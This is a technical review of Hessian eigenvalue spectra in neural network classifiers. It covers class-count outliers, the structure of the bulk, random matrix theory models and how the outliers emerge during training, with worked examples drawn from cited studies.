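The elbow rule does best, giving exactly C in six of the fifteen runs, C − 1 in five and C + 1 in two. It clearly misses in the other two, both with SGD, where it gives 7 for five clusters and 15 for ten. The threshold was less arbitrary than "by eye" suggests, because the group used the same value, 0.003, for all five gradient-descent runs. But with the wider clusters, they lowered it from 0.015 to 0.005 for the run with 50 clusters.

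The other four runs used tanh units, with 2, 5, 10 and 20 clusters, and the group gives no elbow count for them. The gap rule gave 2, 2, 2 and 3, and the ratio rule gave 3, 17, 4 and 4. The claim that the count matches the number of classes therefore depends on the ReLU runs.

Even those runs don't show whether the number of outliers is C − 1 or C. In 13 of the 19 runs, the ratio rule gives one more than the gap rule. This could be because the last outlier is of intermediate size, or because the two calculations number the eigenvalues differently. With 50 clusters, the three rules give 49, 50 and 51 in every run.

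### Looking past the C-th eigenvalue

Computing only the C largest eigenvalues can't test the count, because the next one might be nearly as large.

A ratio that Ghorbani and colleagues tracked during training has a similar limitation. They divided the largest eigenvalue by the C-th, reasoning that C − 1 outliers would make the ratio much larger than 1. But a single outlier would do the same, and C outliers of equal size would give a ratio of 1 however far they stood above the bulk. The ratio therefore can't show how many outliers there are, though it is useful for their purpose, which was to compare how far the top eigenvalue stands out in two networks.

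A fair test would compute several times C eigenvalues, or more than C² to detect a possible second group. It would report each eigenvalue's residual, since a gap much wider than the residuals is unlikely to be a numerical error. It would also fix the counting rule in advance and apply the same rule to problems with different numbers of classes.

Gur-Ari and colleagues came close to this with CIFAR-100. They computed the top 1,000 eigenvalues for a fully connected network with two layers of 256 units and averaged the density over 200 realisations. On a logarithmic axis, the density has a clear dip around the 100th eigenvalue. This is good evidence that the boundary moves with the number of classes, since they computed ten times as many eigenvalues as there are classes. But they could not locate the dip exactly, so the result doesn't distinguish 99 outliers from 100.

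### Nine outliers for ten classes

Ghorbani and colleagues are a weak source for C − 1. They credit Sagun's group with finding roughly "number of classes - 1" outliers, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the same finding as roughly K outliers, where K is the number of classes. They don't report a count of their own in either place.

Better evidence comes from how the eigenvectors move during training. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much the space spanned by the top d eigenvectors at one training step overlaps with the corresponding space at later steps. The overlap is 1 if the spaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. They did this for a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with d between 2 and 20. The average overlap stayed roughly level up to d = 9 and fell steadily from d = 10.

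Nine stable directions would produce such a kink. If training replaced all the others, the overlap would be 9/d, which is 0.9 for d = 10 and 0.45 for d = 20. In a footnote, Gur-Ari and colleagues suggest that C − 1 may be the better description, but they call the eigenvalues inconclusive. In a smaller MNIST network, they had marked ten eigenvalues as standing out. Both findings can be right, because a tenth eigenvalue only slightly above the bulk could have an eigenvector that mixes with those of the bulk.

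Softmax regression with two classes shows how one outlier can fall behind the rest. With orthogonal class centres, its two nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Now let the centres μ₁ and μ₂ be unit vectors with inner product ρ. If the model gives the wrong class probability ε on every example, the softmax matrix is

A = ε(1 − ε) [[1, −1], [−1, 1]],

whose nonzero eigenvalue is 2ε(1 − ε). The Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are this number times those of ½(μ₁μ₁ᵀ + μ₂μ₂ᵀ). That matrix has eigenvectors μ₁ + μ₂ and μ₁ − μ₂, with eigenvalues ½(1 + ρ) and ½(1 − ρ). The Hessian therefore has the eigenvalues

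ε(1 − ε)(1 + ρ) and ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.9, the larger eigenvalue is 19 times the smaller. The larger corresponds to a weight change that pushes every example towards the same class, and the smaller to one that pushes the two classes apart. If the centres are opposite, this order reverses. Subtracting the overall mean from two equally common clusters gives ρ = −1, which leaves a single nonzero eigenvalue.

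Whether the smaller eigenvalue still counts as an outlier depends on the scatter within each class. Suppose that the examples vary around their centres with variance 0.01 in each of many coordinates, that there are as many examples as coordinates, and that ε is still the same for all examples. In units of ε(1 − ε), the upper edge of the bulk is then at about 0.08, according to random matrix theory. At ρ = 0.9, the two outliers are at about 1.94 and 0.14. At ρ = 0.99, the smaller eigenvalue is no longer separate from the bulk.

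With ten classes, the same effect leaves nine outliers. In the earlier example with ε = 0.1, the ten large eigenvalues were all 0.01. If every pair of class centres has inner product ρ = 0.9, nine of these eigenvalues rise to about 0.0195 and the tenth falls to 0.001. The next largest eigenvalue is about 0.0005, so the tenth looks like part of the lower group. For any number of classes C, one of the C large eigenvalues is multiplied by 1 − ρ and the other C − 1 grow.

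The nine eigenvalues are exactly equal because swapping any two classes leaves the problem unchanged. Arjevani explains the clusters in real spectra with a related idea, that a nearby, more symmetric configuration has large groups of equal eigenvalues, which spread out when the symmetry is broken. Real classes are not interchangeable, and the gap rule fails because the outliers are unequal.

Strongly correlated class centres are plausible in trained networks, because the inputs to most layers are ReLU features, which share a large mean. In the networks that *Dissecting Hessian* examines, the part of the inputs' second-moment matrix due to this mean was on average 12 times as large as the part due to variation around it, and ranged from 2.3 to 30 times as large. Two of the 2026 measurements also fit, since Liao and Kyrillidis, and Kühn and Rosenow, each found a leading group of nine eigenvalues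 in ten-class networks.

*Dissecting Hessian* also proves that, for a large two-layer network with random weights and Gaussian inputs, the Hessian with respect to the first layer's outputs has rank approximately C − 1. The rank is about C − 1 rather than C because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the loss. The eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to a layer's weights are roughly products of the output Hessian's eigenvalues and those of the inputs' second-moment matrix. If the inputs' shared mean gives the second-moment matrix one dominant eigenvalue, the layer's weight Hessian also has about C − 1 outliers.

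### A second group of about C² eigenvalues

In the 2020 paper, Papyan proposed a finer pattern, with two levels of outliers above a further group of smaller ones. It applies to several matrices built from vectors that carry a class label, including the features in each layer and the gradients that make up G. For ten classes, the full scheme is:

| Part of the spectrum | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
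| Largest outlier | 1 | mean of all the vectors |
| Next outliers | 9 | class means around the overall mean |
| Smaller outliers | about 90 | group means, one for each pair of class and logit, around their class mean |
| Main bulk | the rest | individual examples around their group mean |

The smaller outliers are the ones that can merge into a "mini-bulk".

Papyan traced each part to its source with a procedure called a knockout. To test whether a matrix B causes some feature of the spectrum of A, one removes B and checks whether the feature disappears. The removal can be a simple subtraction, A − B. Alternatively, a projection removes from A every direction on which B acts:

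(I − BB⁺) A (I − BB⁺),

where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B and BB⁺ projects onto B's column space. Suppose A has outliers at 10 and 8 and a bulk below 1. Projecting out the two outlier eigenvectors leaves only the bulk, whereas projecting out two random directions among millions would hardly change the outliers. A feature's disappearance is therefore informative, although it shows only which directions carry the feature, and not why training produced them.

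Papyan examined G for a VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. The finer structure was not visible in the ordinary spectrum, so Papyan estimated the spectrum of the logarithm of G, which had three separate clusters of eigenvalues. Removing the class means eliminated the right cluster, which contained the ten outliers. Removing the variation of group means around class means eliminated the left cluster, and removing the variation among individual examples eliminated the large middle cluster.

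In this network, the group that should contain about 90 smaller outliers lay below the main bulk, whereas the general scheme places it above. Training for more epochs moved the group away from the main bulk, and using more training examples made the two merge.

The scheme fits better in the last layer of an eight-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST. There, the spectrum of the layer's part of G had ten outliers, then a mini-bulk, then a narrow main bulk near zero. Papyan found the same order in the deeper layers for the backpropagated errors, which are the derivatives of the loss with respect to a layer's outputs, taken for every possible label. These plots cover the top 750 eigenvalues, far more than C², so they could have shown a different number. The mini-bulk's presence in G is a reason to expect one in the full Hessian, but Papyan's summary leaves that entry blank, so it has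 not yet been measured.

A count of C² is slightly too high. For each example, the gradients for all possible labels cancel when weighted by the predicted probabilities. Because the 2020 paper uses these weights in its averages, the C group means of each class satisfy a linear relation, so the C² group means span at most C(C − 1) directions. For ten classes that gives 90, with ten in the upper levels and 80 in the second group, as in the softmax regression. In more detailed plots of G, Papyan also assigns 80 eigenvalues to the second group and describes a final ten as too small to appear.

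It is also doubtful that the Hessian has a single largest outlier. Papyan demonstrated one for features and backpropagated errors. In the softmax regression, however, the overall mean of the cluster centres lies along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue shrinks as the classes become more correlated. Vigna and Bontemps say this direction has the smallest of the C outlier eigenvalues and credit the prediction to Papyan, but in Papyan's 2020 scheme it has the largest.

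### Counting layer by layer

Each layer has its own block of the Hessian, containing the second derivatives with respect to that layer's weights alone. Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the spectra of these blocks in VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report C outliers in almost all layers, though again only for ten-class problems. They counted peaks in smoothed Lanczos estimates, where two neighbouring eigenvalues can merge into one peak, so their count can't distinguish nine outliers from ten.

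A network with ten outliers in each of several layers still has only ten overall. The cluster centre of a class is one long vector with a section for every layer. Its contribution to G has a single nonzero eigenvalue, proportional to the vector's squared length. For example, if the sections for two layers have squared lengths 3 and 2, each layer's block has one outlier, at 3 and 2 in suitable units, and the whole network has one at 5.

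The top eigenvectors extend across layers. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the top eigenvector had many nonzero entries in every layer. The largest entries corresponded to the output layer's weights, but these were only about four times as large as typical entries for the first hidden layer.

Layers near the input may have fewer visible outliers. In Papyan's eight-layer networks, the eigenvalues due to class means, for both features and backpropagated errors, were inside the bulk in the early layers and emerged from it in deeper ones. *Dissecting Hessian* also describes the structure behind its layerwise results as weaker in the early layers of larger networks. Its layerwise spectra have a gap near C at initialisation and after training on true labels, but not after training on random labels. Gur-Ari and colleagues counted ten large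 eigenvalues with random labels, but in the Hessian of a whole network.

### How closely the count follows the classes

For ordinary image classifiers and synthetic clusters, the number of eigenvalues in the leading group grows with C and is usually C or C − 1. This isn't an exact law, because different counting rules can give different counts for the same spectrum, and because the smallest eigenvalue in the group can shrink continuously into the bulk. There may also be further structure below the group.

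The difference between C and C − 1 matters when researchers use the top C eigenvectors as a fixed subspace. With ten classes, if only nine directions are stable, the tenth may be a bulk direction that changes from one measurement to the next. Computing a few dozen extra eigenvalues and repeating the analysis with C − 1 eigenvectors would show whether the result depends on this choice.

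## What is the bulk made of?

Part of the bulk comes from the limited rank of the Gauss-Newton term G. Each training example adds at most C − 1 to that rank, so at least P − N(C − 1) of G's eigenvalues are exactly zero. For Papyan's network of 28 million parameters, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, that is at least 27.55 million eigenvalues, or 98.4 percent of the total.

This argument only works when N(C − 1) is smaller than the number of parameters. On ImageNet, N(C − 1) is above a billion, so the bound doesn't guarantee any zero eigenvalues for a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters.

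How a network uses its parameters can also limit the rank. A network of linear layers, however deep, computes a single matrix with one entry for each pair of input and output. Changing the parameters affects the output only through this matrix, so the rank of G is at most the number of inputs times the number of outputs. For MNIST that is 7,840, however many examples or parameters there are. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) gives a much lower limit for linear networks whose layers are balanced in size, the square of the smallest layer width. This limit is too low. For example, in a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), changing w₁ and changing w₂ alter the output in different ways, so G has two nonzero eigenvalues, but the formula allows only one.

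None of these limits covers the full Hessian, because a single example can give the residual term E full rank. The earlier network with two weights has output w₁w₂, target 1 and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1.1 the output is 1.21, so the error is 0.21. G has eigenvalues 2.42 and 0, and E has eigenvalues 0.21 and −0.21. Their sum, the Hessian, has eigenvalues 2.63 and −0.21, so adding E turns G's zero eigenvalue into a small negative one.

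Adding a matrix of rank r changes the number of eigenvalues above any given value by at most r. In Papyan's network, these counts can therefore differ between the Hessian and E by at most 450,000, which is 1.6 percent of the eigenvalues. Almost the whole bulk must then come from E, even if E is small.

### How large is the residual term?

Sagun and colleagues neglected E near the end of training for two reasons. First, they suggested that the errors might be uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the logits. Second, the Hessian's negative eigenvalues, which can only come from E, were far smaller in magnitude than the outliers, so E's effect had to be small unless its positive and negative eigenvalues were very unequal in magnitude.

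Papyan measured E and found that it was never negligible compared with G. In the VGG11 trained on MNIST, the bulk of the training Hessian closely followed E's spectrum, including its upper tail, and G's bulk was much smaller. For the test loss, the bulks of G and E were closer in size, and the upper tail came from G.

The two groups were partly comparing E with different things, since E can be small beside the outliers and still make up nearly all the rest of the spectrum. But they do disagree about late training, when Papyan also saw G itself shrink below E on CIFAR-10.

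Under cross-entropy, E may not be negligible compared with G even when the network fits the training data, because both terms shrink as the network grows more confident. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 − ε, the errors that multiply the second derivatives in E and the entries of the softmax matrix in G are both of order ε. Under squared loss, only E shrinks, because the corresponding matrix in G is constant. Singh and colleagues use squared loss, so they can treat the Hessian as G once the loss is low.

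*Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (Granziol, 2020) gives a counterexample for cross-entropy. A VGG-16 classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with a loss of about 0.001, yet its Hessian had an eigenvalue of −0.004 or lower. G has no negative eigenvalues, so E had not vanished.

### A nearly symmetric spectrum with heavy tails

Papyan found E's spectrum almost perfectly symmetric about zero, which the architecture partly explains. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, the logits are linear in any one layer's weights as long as the other layers' weights stay fixed and no unit's input crosses zero. Second derivatives within a layer are then zero, so E has a zero diagonal and its eigenvalues sum to zero. With only two layers, every eigenvalue λ has a partner −λ, so the symmetry is exact. In deeper networks the eigenvalues must still sum to zero but need not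 pair up, so this doesn't fully explain Papyan's result, which also came from a network with batch normalisation.

Papyan studied the tails by computing E for the test loss of a VGG11 trained on 1,351 MNIST digits per class. Over part of the range, the density of eigenvalues fell roughly as |λ|^−2.7, or by a factor of about 500 for each tenfold increase in |λ|. A second estimate, which used the logarithm of |λ|, gave an exponent of −2.2, and Papyan considered it more precise. Both fits had an R² of 0.99, so a good fit isn't enough to determine the exponent. Both also describe only one matrix.

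In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found power-law tails in a language model with 150 million parameters. Their Lanczos runs were long enough to resolve eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude. In the resolved part of the tail, the k-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as 1/k, so the density fell roughly as λ^−2. This is less steep than in either of Papyan's fits, though the network and data were very different.

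It is unsettled whether E has outliers of its own. Papyan saw none, but Granziol found some in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, though they were smaller than those of G.

### What the negative eigenvalues imply

Some eigenvalues were still negative after long training, so Sagun and colleagues concluded that their networks had not reached a minimum. They thought convergence might take exponentially long and hardly mattered for test performance.

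Plain cross-entropy may have no minimum, because ever larger logits can keep lowering the loss. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevents this. It also adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian once the penalty is included in the loss. Papyan and Granziol both used a weight decay of 0.0005, so an eigenvalue of −0.0003 in the loss alone would become positive with the penalty. Granziol's −0.004 would still be negative, so the VGG-16 was not at a minimum of the penalised loss either.

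Gradient descent moves extremely slowly along directions of slightly negative curvature. Granziol's schedule for a VGG-16 without batch normalisation ends with a step size of 0.0005. At that step size and without momentum, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.004 grows by 0.0002 percent per step and takes about 350,000 steps to double. The loss also has little room to fall. From a loss of 0.001, a constant curvature of −0.004 would bring it to zero within a distance of about 0.7. Cross-entropy can't go below zero, so the downward curvature must weaken before that point.

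Some small negative eigenvalues are numerical errors. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) excludes Hessians computed by finite differences because that method made half of the curvatures spuriously negative. Sagun and colleagues and Granziol used exact Hessian-vector products, so this problem doesn't explain their results. The error is a greater concern for the largest language models, where researchers have gone back to finite differences.

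### Two classical laws and why they fail

Random matrix theory predicts the spectra of large matrices with random entries. If the bulk followed one of its standard laws, one or two parameters would describe the distribution of millions of eigenvalues.

The semicircle law applies to a large symmetric P × P matrix whose entries are independent apart from the symmetry, with mean zero and variance σ²/P. Its eigenvalues have the density

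ρ(λ) = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²), for |λ| ≤ 2σ.

The Marchenko-Pastur law applies to the average of the outer products of n random vectors, each with P independent entries of mean zero and variance σ². With q = P/n, the nonzero eigenvalues have the density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqσ²λ), where λ± = σ²(1 ± √q)²,

between λ₋ and λ₊. If q is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues are exactly zero.

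The Marchenko–Pastur law looks suitable for G, which is an average of outer products, and the semicircle law for E, which can have eigenvalues of either sign. Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, modelled the two terms this way for squared loss and treated them as independent. They used the model to estimate how many negative eigenvalues a critical point has at a given loss, which they call its energy. In the model, every critical point below a threshold loss is a minimum, and just above the threshold the number of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the loss minus the threshold.

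The exponent 3/2 comes from the shape of the bulk's edge, where the density rises as the square root of the distance from the edge. If the edge moves a distance x below zero, the share of eigenvalues below zero is the area under this square-root curve, which is proportional to x^(3/2). The argument would not apply to a bulk with a long tail, because it has no such edge.

Measured spectra conflict with both laws. Under the semicircle law, no eigenvalue lies more than two standard deviations from zero, but a density that falls as |λ|^−2.7 extends much further. For 28 million parameters and 450,000 vectors, q is about 62, so under the Marchenko-Pastur law the nonzero eigenvalues should lie between 47σ² and 79σ², with a wide gap between them and zero. In the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, Granziol found no gap in G, and most of the nonzero eigenvalues were crowded near zero. E also had a sharp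 peak there, whereas the semicircle is broad and rounded. Finite size shouldn't cause such discrepancies in a network with more than ten million parameters.

Granziol proposed two alternatives. One is a product of several random matrices, a natural choice because derivatives in a deep network involve products of its weight matrices. Such products have many eigenvalues near zero, and some exactly at zero if the matrices' dimensions differ greatly. Granziol fitted E with a density proportional to |λ|^(−2+2/l), where l is the number of matrices, and reported excellent agreement.

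That formula describes eigenvalues spread over the complex plane, as those of a non-symmetric product are, but the eigenvalues of E are real. On the real line, the area under the curve near zero is infinite for any l of 2 or more, so the formula at best describes the shape away from zero. Its exponent also never goes below −2, and both of Papyan's fits were steeper.

The other alternative is a sparse random matrix, in which most entries are zero. Its spectrum also has a peak at zero, with tails that extend beyond the semicircle. But when Granziol sampled rows of the VGG-16's Hessian, only about 8 percent of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁸, the precision limit of the GPU, while about 84 percent were below 10⁻⁶. Most entries are small but not zero, and Granziol concluded that sparsity alone cannot determine the spectrum.

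Random matrices describe the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues better than they describe the overall density. Baskerville and colleagues (2021), in *Applicability of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning*, found that these spacings agreed very well with those of symmetric Gaussian matrices, across several architectures and data sets. In those matrices neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, so very small gaps are rarer than they would be among independent random numbers. Many kinds of random matrix share this property even though their overall densities differ, so the agreement doesn't show that the bulk has a semicircular density. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, built a model of the Hessian on these shared properties.

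### A proof for two-layer networks

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, proved that a generalised Marchenko-Pastur law holds during training in a simple setting. Their network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent on the whole training set adjusts only the first layer's weights. The inputs are independent Gaussian vectors with d coordinates, and the labels depend on a few directions in input space, plus noise. N and d grow at a fixed ratio δ = N/d, while the numbers of hidden units and training steps stay fixed. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, and bounds on the derivatives of the activation and the loss.

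The result concerns E's block for the weights θ of a single hidden unit. Up to a constant factor, this block is

(1/N) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on example i, times the second derivative of the unit's activation. For a network with only one hidden unit, a different choice of gᵢ gives the whole Hessian.

If every gᵢ were 1, the eigenvalues would follow the ordinary Marchenko-Pastur law. For unequal gᵢ, let α(z) be the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues, where z is a complex number with positive imaginary part. This function determines the density, and in the limit it solves

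z + 1/α = δ · E[g / (δ + gα)],

where E[·] is the average over the limiting distribution of the gᵢ. Textbook theorems give this equation when the gᵢ are independent of the inputs. After training they aren't, because the weights have adapted to the same examples. Montanari and Wang showed that this dependence amounts to a low-rank change, which can create outliers but leaves the limiting bulk as it was.

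Unequal gᵢ may also explain why real spectra have no gap. When there are far more parameters than vectors, independent random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and each nonzero eigenvalue is roughly one vector's gᵢ times a common factor. The narrow band from 47σ² to 79σ² then spreads out to match the distribution of the gᵢ. In a trained classifier, most examples have tiny errors and a few have large ones, so many eigenvalues would lie close to zero, with a long tail above them. The theorem assumes the gᵢ are bounded, so it cannot produce an unlimited power law. It also doesn't cover deep networks, whose gradient vectors are far from independent.

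## When do the outliers separate from the bulk, and what changes their size?

The classes produce visible outliers when their common directions are strong enough compared with the scatter of individual examples. Random matrix theory gives an exact threshold for a simple model with one direction of unusually large variance hidden in noise.

### The threshold for one planted direction

Averaging the outer products of N independent random vectors with P entries each gives a P × P matrix. Suppose the vectors have variance ℓ in one direction and variance 1 in all the others. With unlimited data, the matrix would have one eigenvalue at ℓ and the rest at 1. With limited data, the eigenvalues at 1 spread out into a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with its upper edge at (1 + √α)², where α = P/N.

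Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out what happens to the planted eigenvalue ℓ when P and N grow together. If ℓ is no larger than 1 + √α, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix ends up at the edge of the bulk, and there is no outlier. If ℓ is above this threshold, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles at

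ℓ(1 + α/(ℓ − 1)).

For example, with four times as many variables as examples, α is 4, the threshold is 3 and the bulk ends at 9. A planted eigenvalue of 5 gives an outlier at 5 × (1 + 4/4) = 10, just outside the bulk. A planted eigenvalue of 2 gives no outlier, although the variance in that direction is twice the variance elsewhere.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. The matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the N × N table of dot products between the vectors, divided by N. The planted direction contributes ℓaaᵀ/N to this table, where a lists the N components along that direction, rescaled to variance 1. When N is large, this contribution creates an eigenvalue at a point z above the bulk only if

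ℓ·g(z) = 1,

where g(z) is the average of 1/(z − κ) over the eigenvalues κ of the rest of the table. The function g falls as z moves away from the bulk, so its largest value in this region is at the edge, where it equals 1/(1 + √α). If ℓ is below 1 + √α, the product ℓ·g(z) never reaches 1 and the equation has no solution. In the example, g(9) is 1/3, which gives the threshold of 3, and g(10) is 1/5, which puts the outlier for ℓ = 5 at 10.

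Baik and colleagues proved the result only for complex Gaussian data with at least as many examples as variables, so their theorem doesn't cover α = 4. They only conjectured it for real data. Baik and Silverstein (2004) built on a preprint of that work in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* and found the outlier's position for real and non-Gaussian data and for every α.

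Baik and Silverstein also tested the formula on 1,000 simulated Gaussian examples with 2,000 variables each, using planted eigenvalues of 3 and 4. The formula predicts outliers at 6 and 6.67, and the simulation gave 5.85 and 6.40. The bulk ends at 5.83 (their paper prints 3.41, which doesn't agree with their formula), so the smaller outlier was barely outside it. In a matrix of finite size, an outlier this close to the edge is hard to tell from the largest eigenvalue of the bulk.

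The number of examples affects both the position of an outlier and how clearly it stands out. For a planted eigenvalue of 5:

| α = P/N | Threshold | Edge of the bulk | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 25 | none |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.31 |

More data makes the outlier smaller but moves it further from the bulk in relative terms. With the least data, the largest eigenvalue is 25 and comes entirely from noise, so a large eigenvalue alone is not evidence of structure.

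The Gauss-Newton term G is also an average of outer products. For Papyan's 28-million-parameter network, where α is about 62, the theorem would require a class direction to have nearly nine times the variance of the noise. This is a rough guide at best, because the vectors for different logits of one image depend on each other, and their scatter varies by direction, since G's bulk doesn't follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Training has also fitted the weights to the same examples used to compute G, and the full Hessian includes the residual term E. Sagun and colleagues noted in 2017 that the available theorems required independent inputs.

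The equation ℓ·g(z) = 1 still holds for other bulk shapes, provided the planted part is independent of the rest. If the bulk has a long, thin upper tail, almost all the κ are far below the edge, and g at the edge is roughly 1 divided by the edge's position. A class direction must then be at least about as strong as the largest noise eigenvalue to produce an outlier.

### Outliers that emerge during training

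Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, derived exact thresholds for softmax regression on C equally common Gaussian clusters. The cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1. Each of the d input coordinates has noise of variance 1/λ, so a larger λ means tighter clusters.

When all the weights are zero, every class has the same probability. The block of the Hessian for one class's weights is then proportional to the average outer product of the inputs, and the threshold theorem applies directly. The cluster centres add 1/C to the variance in C directions. Relative to the noise, this makes the planted eigenvalues 1 + λ/C, so outliers appear if

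λ > C√(d/N).

With ten classes and four examples per coordinate, λ must exceed 5, so the noise variance must be below 0.2. With sixteen examples per coordinate, the variance only has to be below 0.4.

Above the threshold, each class's block has C outliers of equal size before training begins. In the full Hessian, each outlier occurs C − 1 times, because at zero weights the softmax matrix is the same for every example and has C − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues. Ten classes therefore give 90 outliers, the same number as in the earlier softmax regression with identical examples in each class. In this model, then, the outliers are present before training, which separates them into larger and smaller ones.

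Ben Arous and colleagues tracked this sorting under stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. At the start of training, the bulk of a class's block stays in place, the outlier along that class's own centre grows, and the other C − 1 outliers shrink. If λ is slightly below the threshold, the block has no outliers at first, but the growing eigenvalue can emerge from the bulk after some training.

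Random Gaussian starting weights can produce additional outliers whose eigenvectors point along the weights and are orthogonal to all the cluster centres, so an outlier early in training does not always indicate class structure. These theorems describe a Hessian computed on fresh data, but the spectra on the training data looked much the same in simulations with 20,000 input coordinates.

In an earlier paper, *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023), the same group (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues) analysed a problem in which the outliers have to emerge during training. The data form four clusters, centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are orthogonal. The clusters at ±μ have one label and those at ±ν have the other. No straight boundary separates the labels, so the classifier needs a hidden layer, which here uses ReLU units.

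In a simulation with 20 hidden units, the output layer's block of the Hessian started with one outlier, caused by the mean that ReLU features share. Four outliers emerged as the hidden units aligned with the cluster centres. The group proved that, when the noise is small, this block is close to a matrix that acts on only four directions, one per cluster. Training sometimes got stuck at a classifier that recognised only some of the clusters, and then fewer outliers emerged.

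Two labels give four outliers here, whereas Gur-Ari and colleagues found only two outliers when they labelled the MNIST digits as even or odd. The output layer's block of the Hessian suggests how both can happen. This block is the average of ε(1 − ε)hhᵀ over the examples, where h is the list of hidden features for an example and ε is the probability the network gives to the wrong label. Clusters whose features point in different directions each produce an outlier, even if they share a label. If the network gives all examples with the same label nearly the same features, those examples produce only one outlier. The number of outliers may therefore depend on how the network represents the data, as well as on the number of labels.

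Montanari and Wang analyzed the harder case in which the Hessian is computed on the training examples. In their problem, the labels depend on a few directions in input space, and gradient descent cannot find some of these in any fixed number of steps as the dimension grows. They proved that if N/d is above a threshold, the Hessian develops a negative outlier below the bulk, and the outlier's eigenvector partly aligns with the directions that gradient descent misses. For a single hidden unit learning the square of the input's component along one direction, the threshold is about six examples per coordinate.

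The loss curves downwards along such an eigenvector, which gives gradient descent a way off the plateau. Montanari and Wang have not proved this last step, but their simulations support it, since networks began to find the hidden direction at about the predicted amount of data. Unlike these outliers, the ones that classes produce are positive and can persist after the network has learned the task.

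### How G grows and then declines

In deep classifiers, the outliers keep changing long after they emerge. When Papyan trained a VGG11 on CIFAR-10, G grew and then shrank relative to E, peaking at about the epoch when the training error began to fall more slowly. Papyan divided all the eigenvalues by the edge of E's bulk, so the plots show only the size of G relative to E.

The softmax probabilities explain part of this. In the softmax regression with orthogonal classes, the large eigenvalues are proportional to ε(1 − ε), where 1 − ε is the probability of the correct class. With ten classes, ε starts at about 0.9. As ε falls, ε(1 − ε) rises until ε reaches ½, by which time the model usually ranks the correct class first, and then decreases. The large eigenvalues should therefore peak near the end of the rapid improvement, although in a deep network the gradients of the logits also change.

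The factor does not explain why G declines relative to E, because the errors in E also shrink in proportion to ε. Confidently misclassified images might be part of the reason. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99, the softmax matrix is almost zero, but the errors for the wrong and correct classes are close to 1 and −1. Such an image adds to E but adds very little to G. Papyan's plots don't separate the contributions of individual images, so they can't confirm this.

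"Trained classifier" can therefore refer to networks with very different spectra. The factor ε(1 − ε) falls 90-fold between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, although a network could classify every training image correctly at both points. The outliers may be prominent when the error levels off and much weaker, or hidden in E's bulk, hundreds of epochs later. Accuracy isn't enough to tell these stages apart, so comparing spectra also requires knowing the training loss. Weight decay and softened labels matter too, since both keep ε from falling to zero.

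### Overlapping classes

Overlap between classes has a similar effect, because it prevents the network from becoming confident about every example. When the correct class has probability 0.8, ε(1 − ε) is 0.16, about 160 times its value at a probability of 0.999. Overlap probably explains why the top two eigenvalues grew when Sagun, Bottou and LeCun widened their two clusters in the plane.

In the theorems on Gaussian clusters, by contrast, wider clusters make the outliers harder to see. The two results are compatible because they concern different numbers of input coordinates. With only two coordinates, there are few directions in which noise could form a bulk, so overlap mainly affects ε. With thousands of coordinates and only a few examples per coordinate, wider clusters also raise the edge of the bulk, which may then move past the outliers even if they have grown.

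Ben Arous and colleagues (2025) could not rule out that outliers disappear and return as the noise increases. Stronger noise widens the spread of the inputs, but it also pushes the softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1, which reduces the curvature in both the bulk and the outliers. They did prove that, for any fixed configuration of weights and centres, sufficiently tight clusters produce at least one outlier.

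### Batch normalisation

Ghorbani and colleagues saw outliers mainly in networks without batch normalisation. These outliers appeared quickly, and the networks that had them trained slowly. Removing batch normalisation from an architecture isolated its effect on the spectrum, but the removal could have slowed training for reasons other than the outliers.

They therefore ran a narrower test, keeping batch normalisation but changing how it calculated its averages. The outliers came back and training slowed dramatically. The two versions had almost exactly the same largest eigenvalue, and their parameters were on the same scale, so the difference in speed comes from how far the largest eigenvalue stands above the rest. As in the two-parameter bowl, the largest eigenvalue limits the step size, which makes progress slower in directions with smaller eigenvalues.

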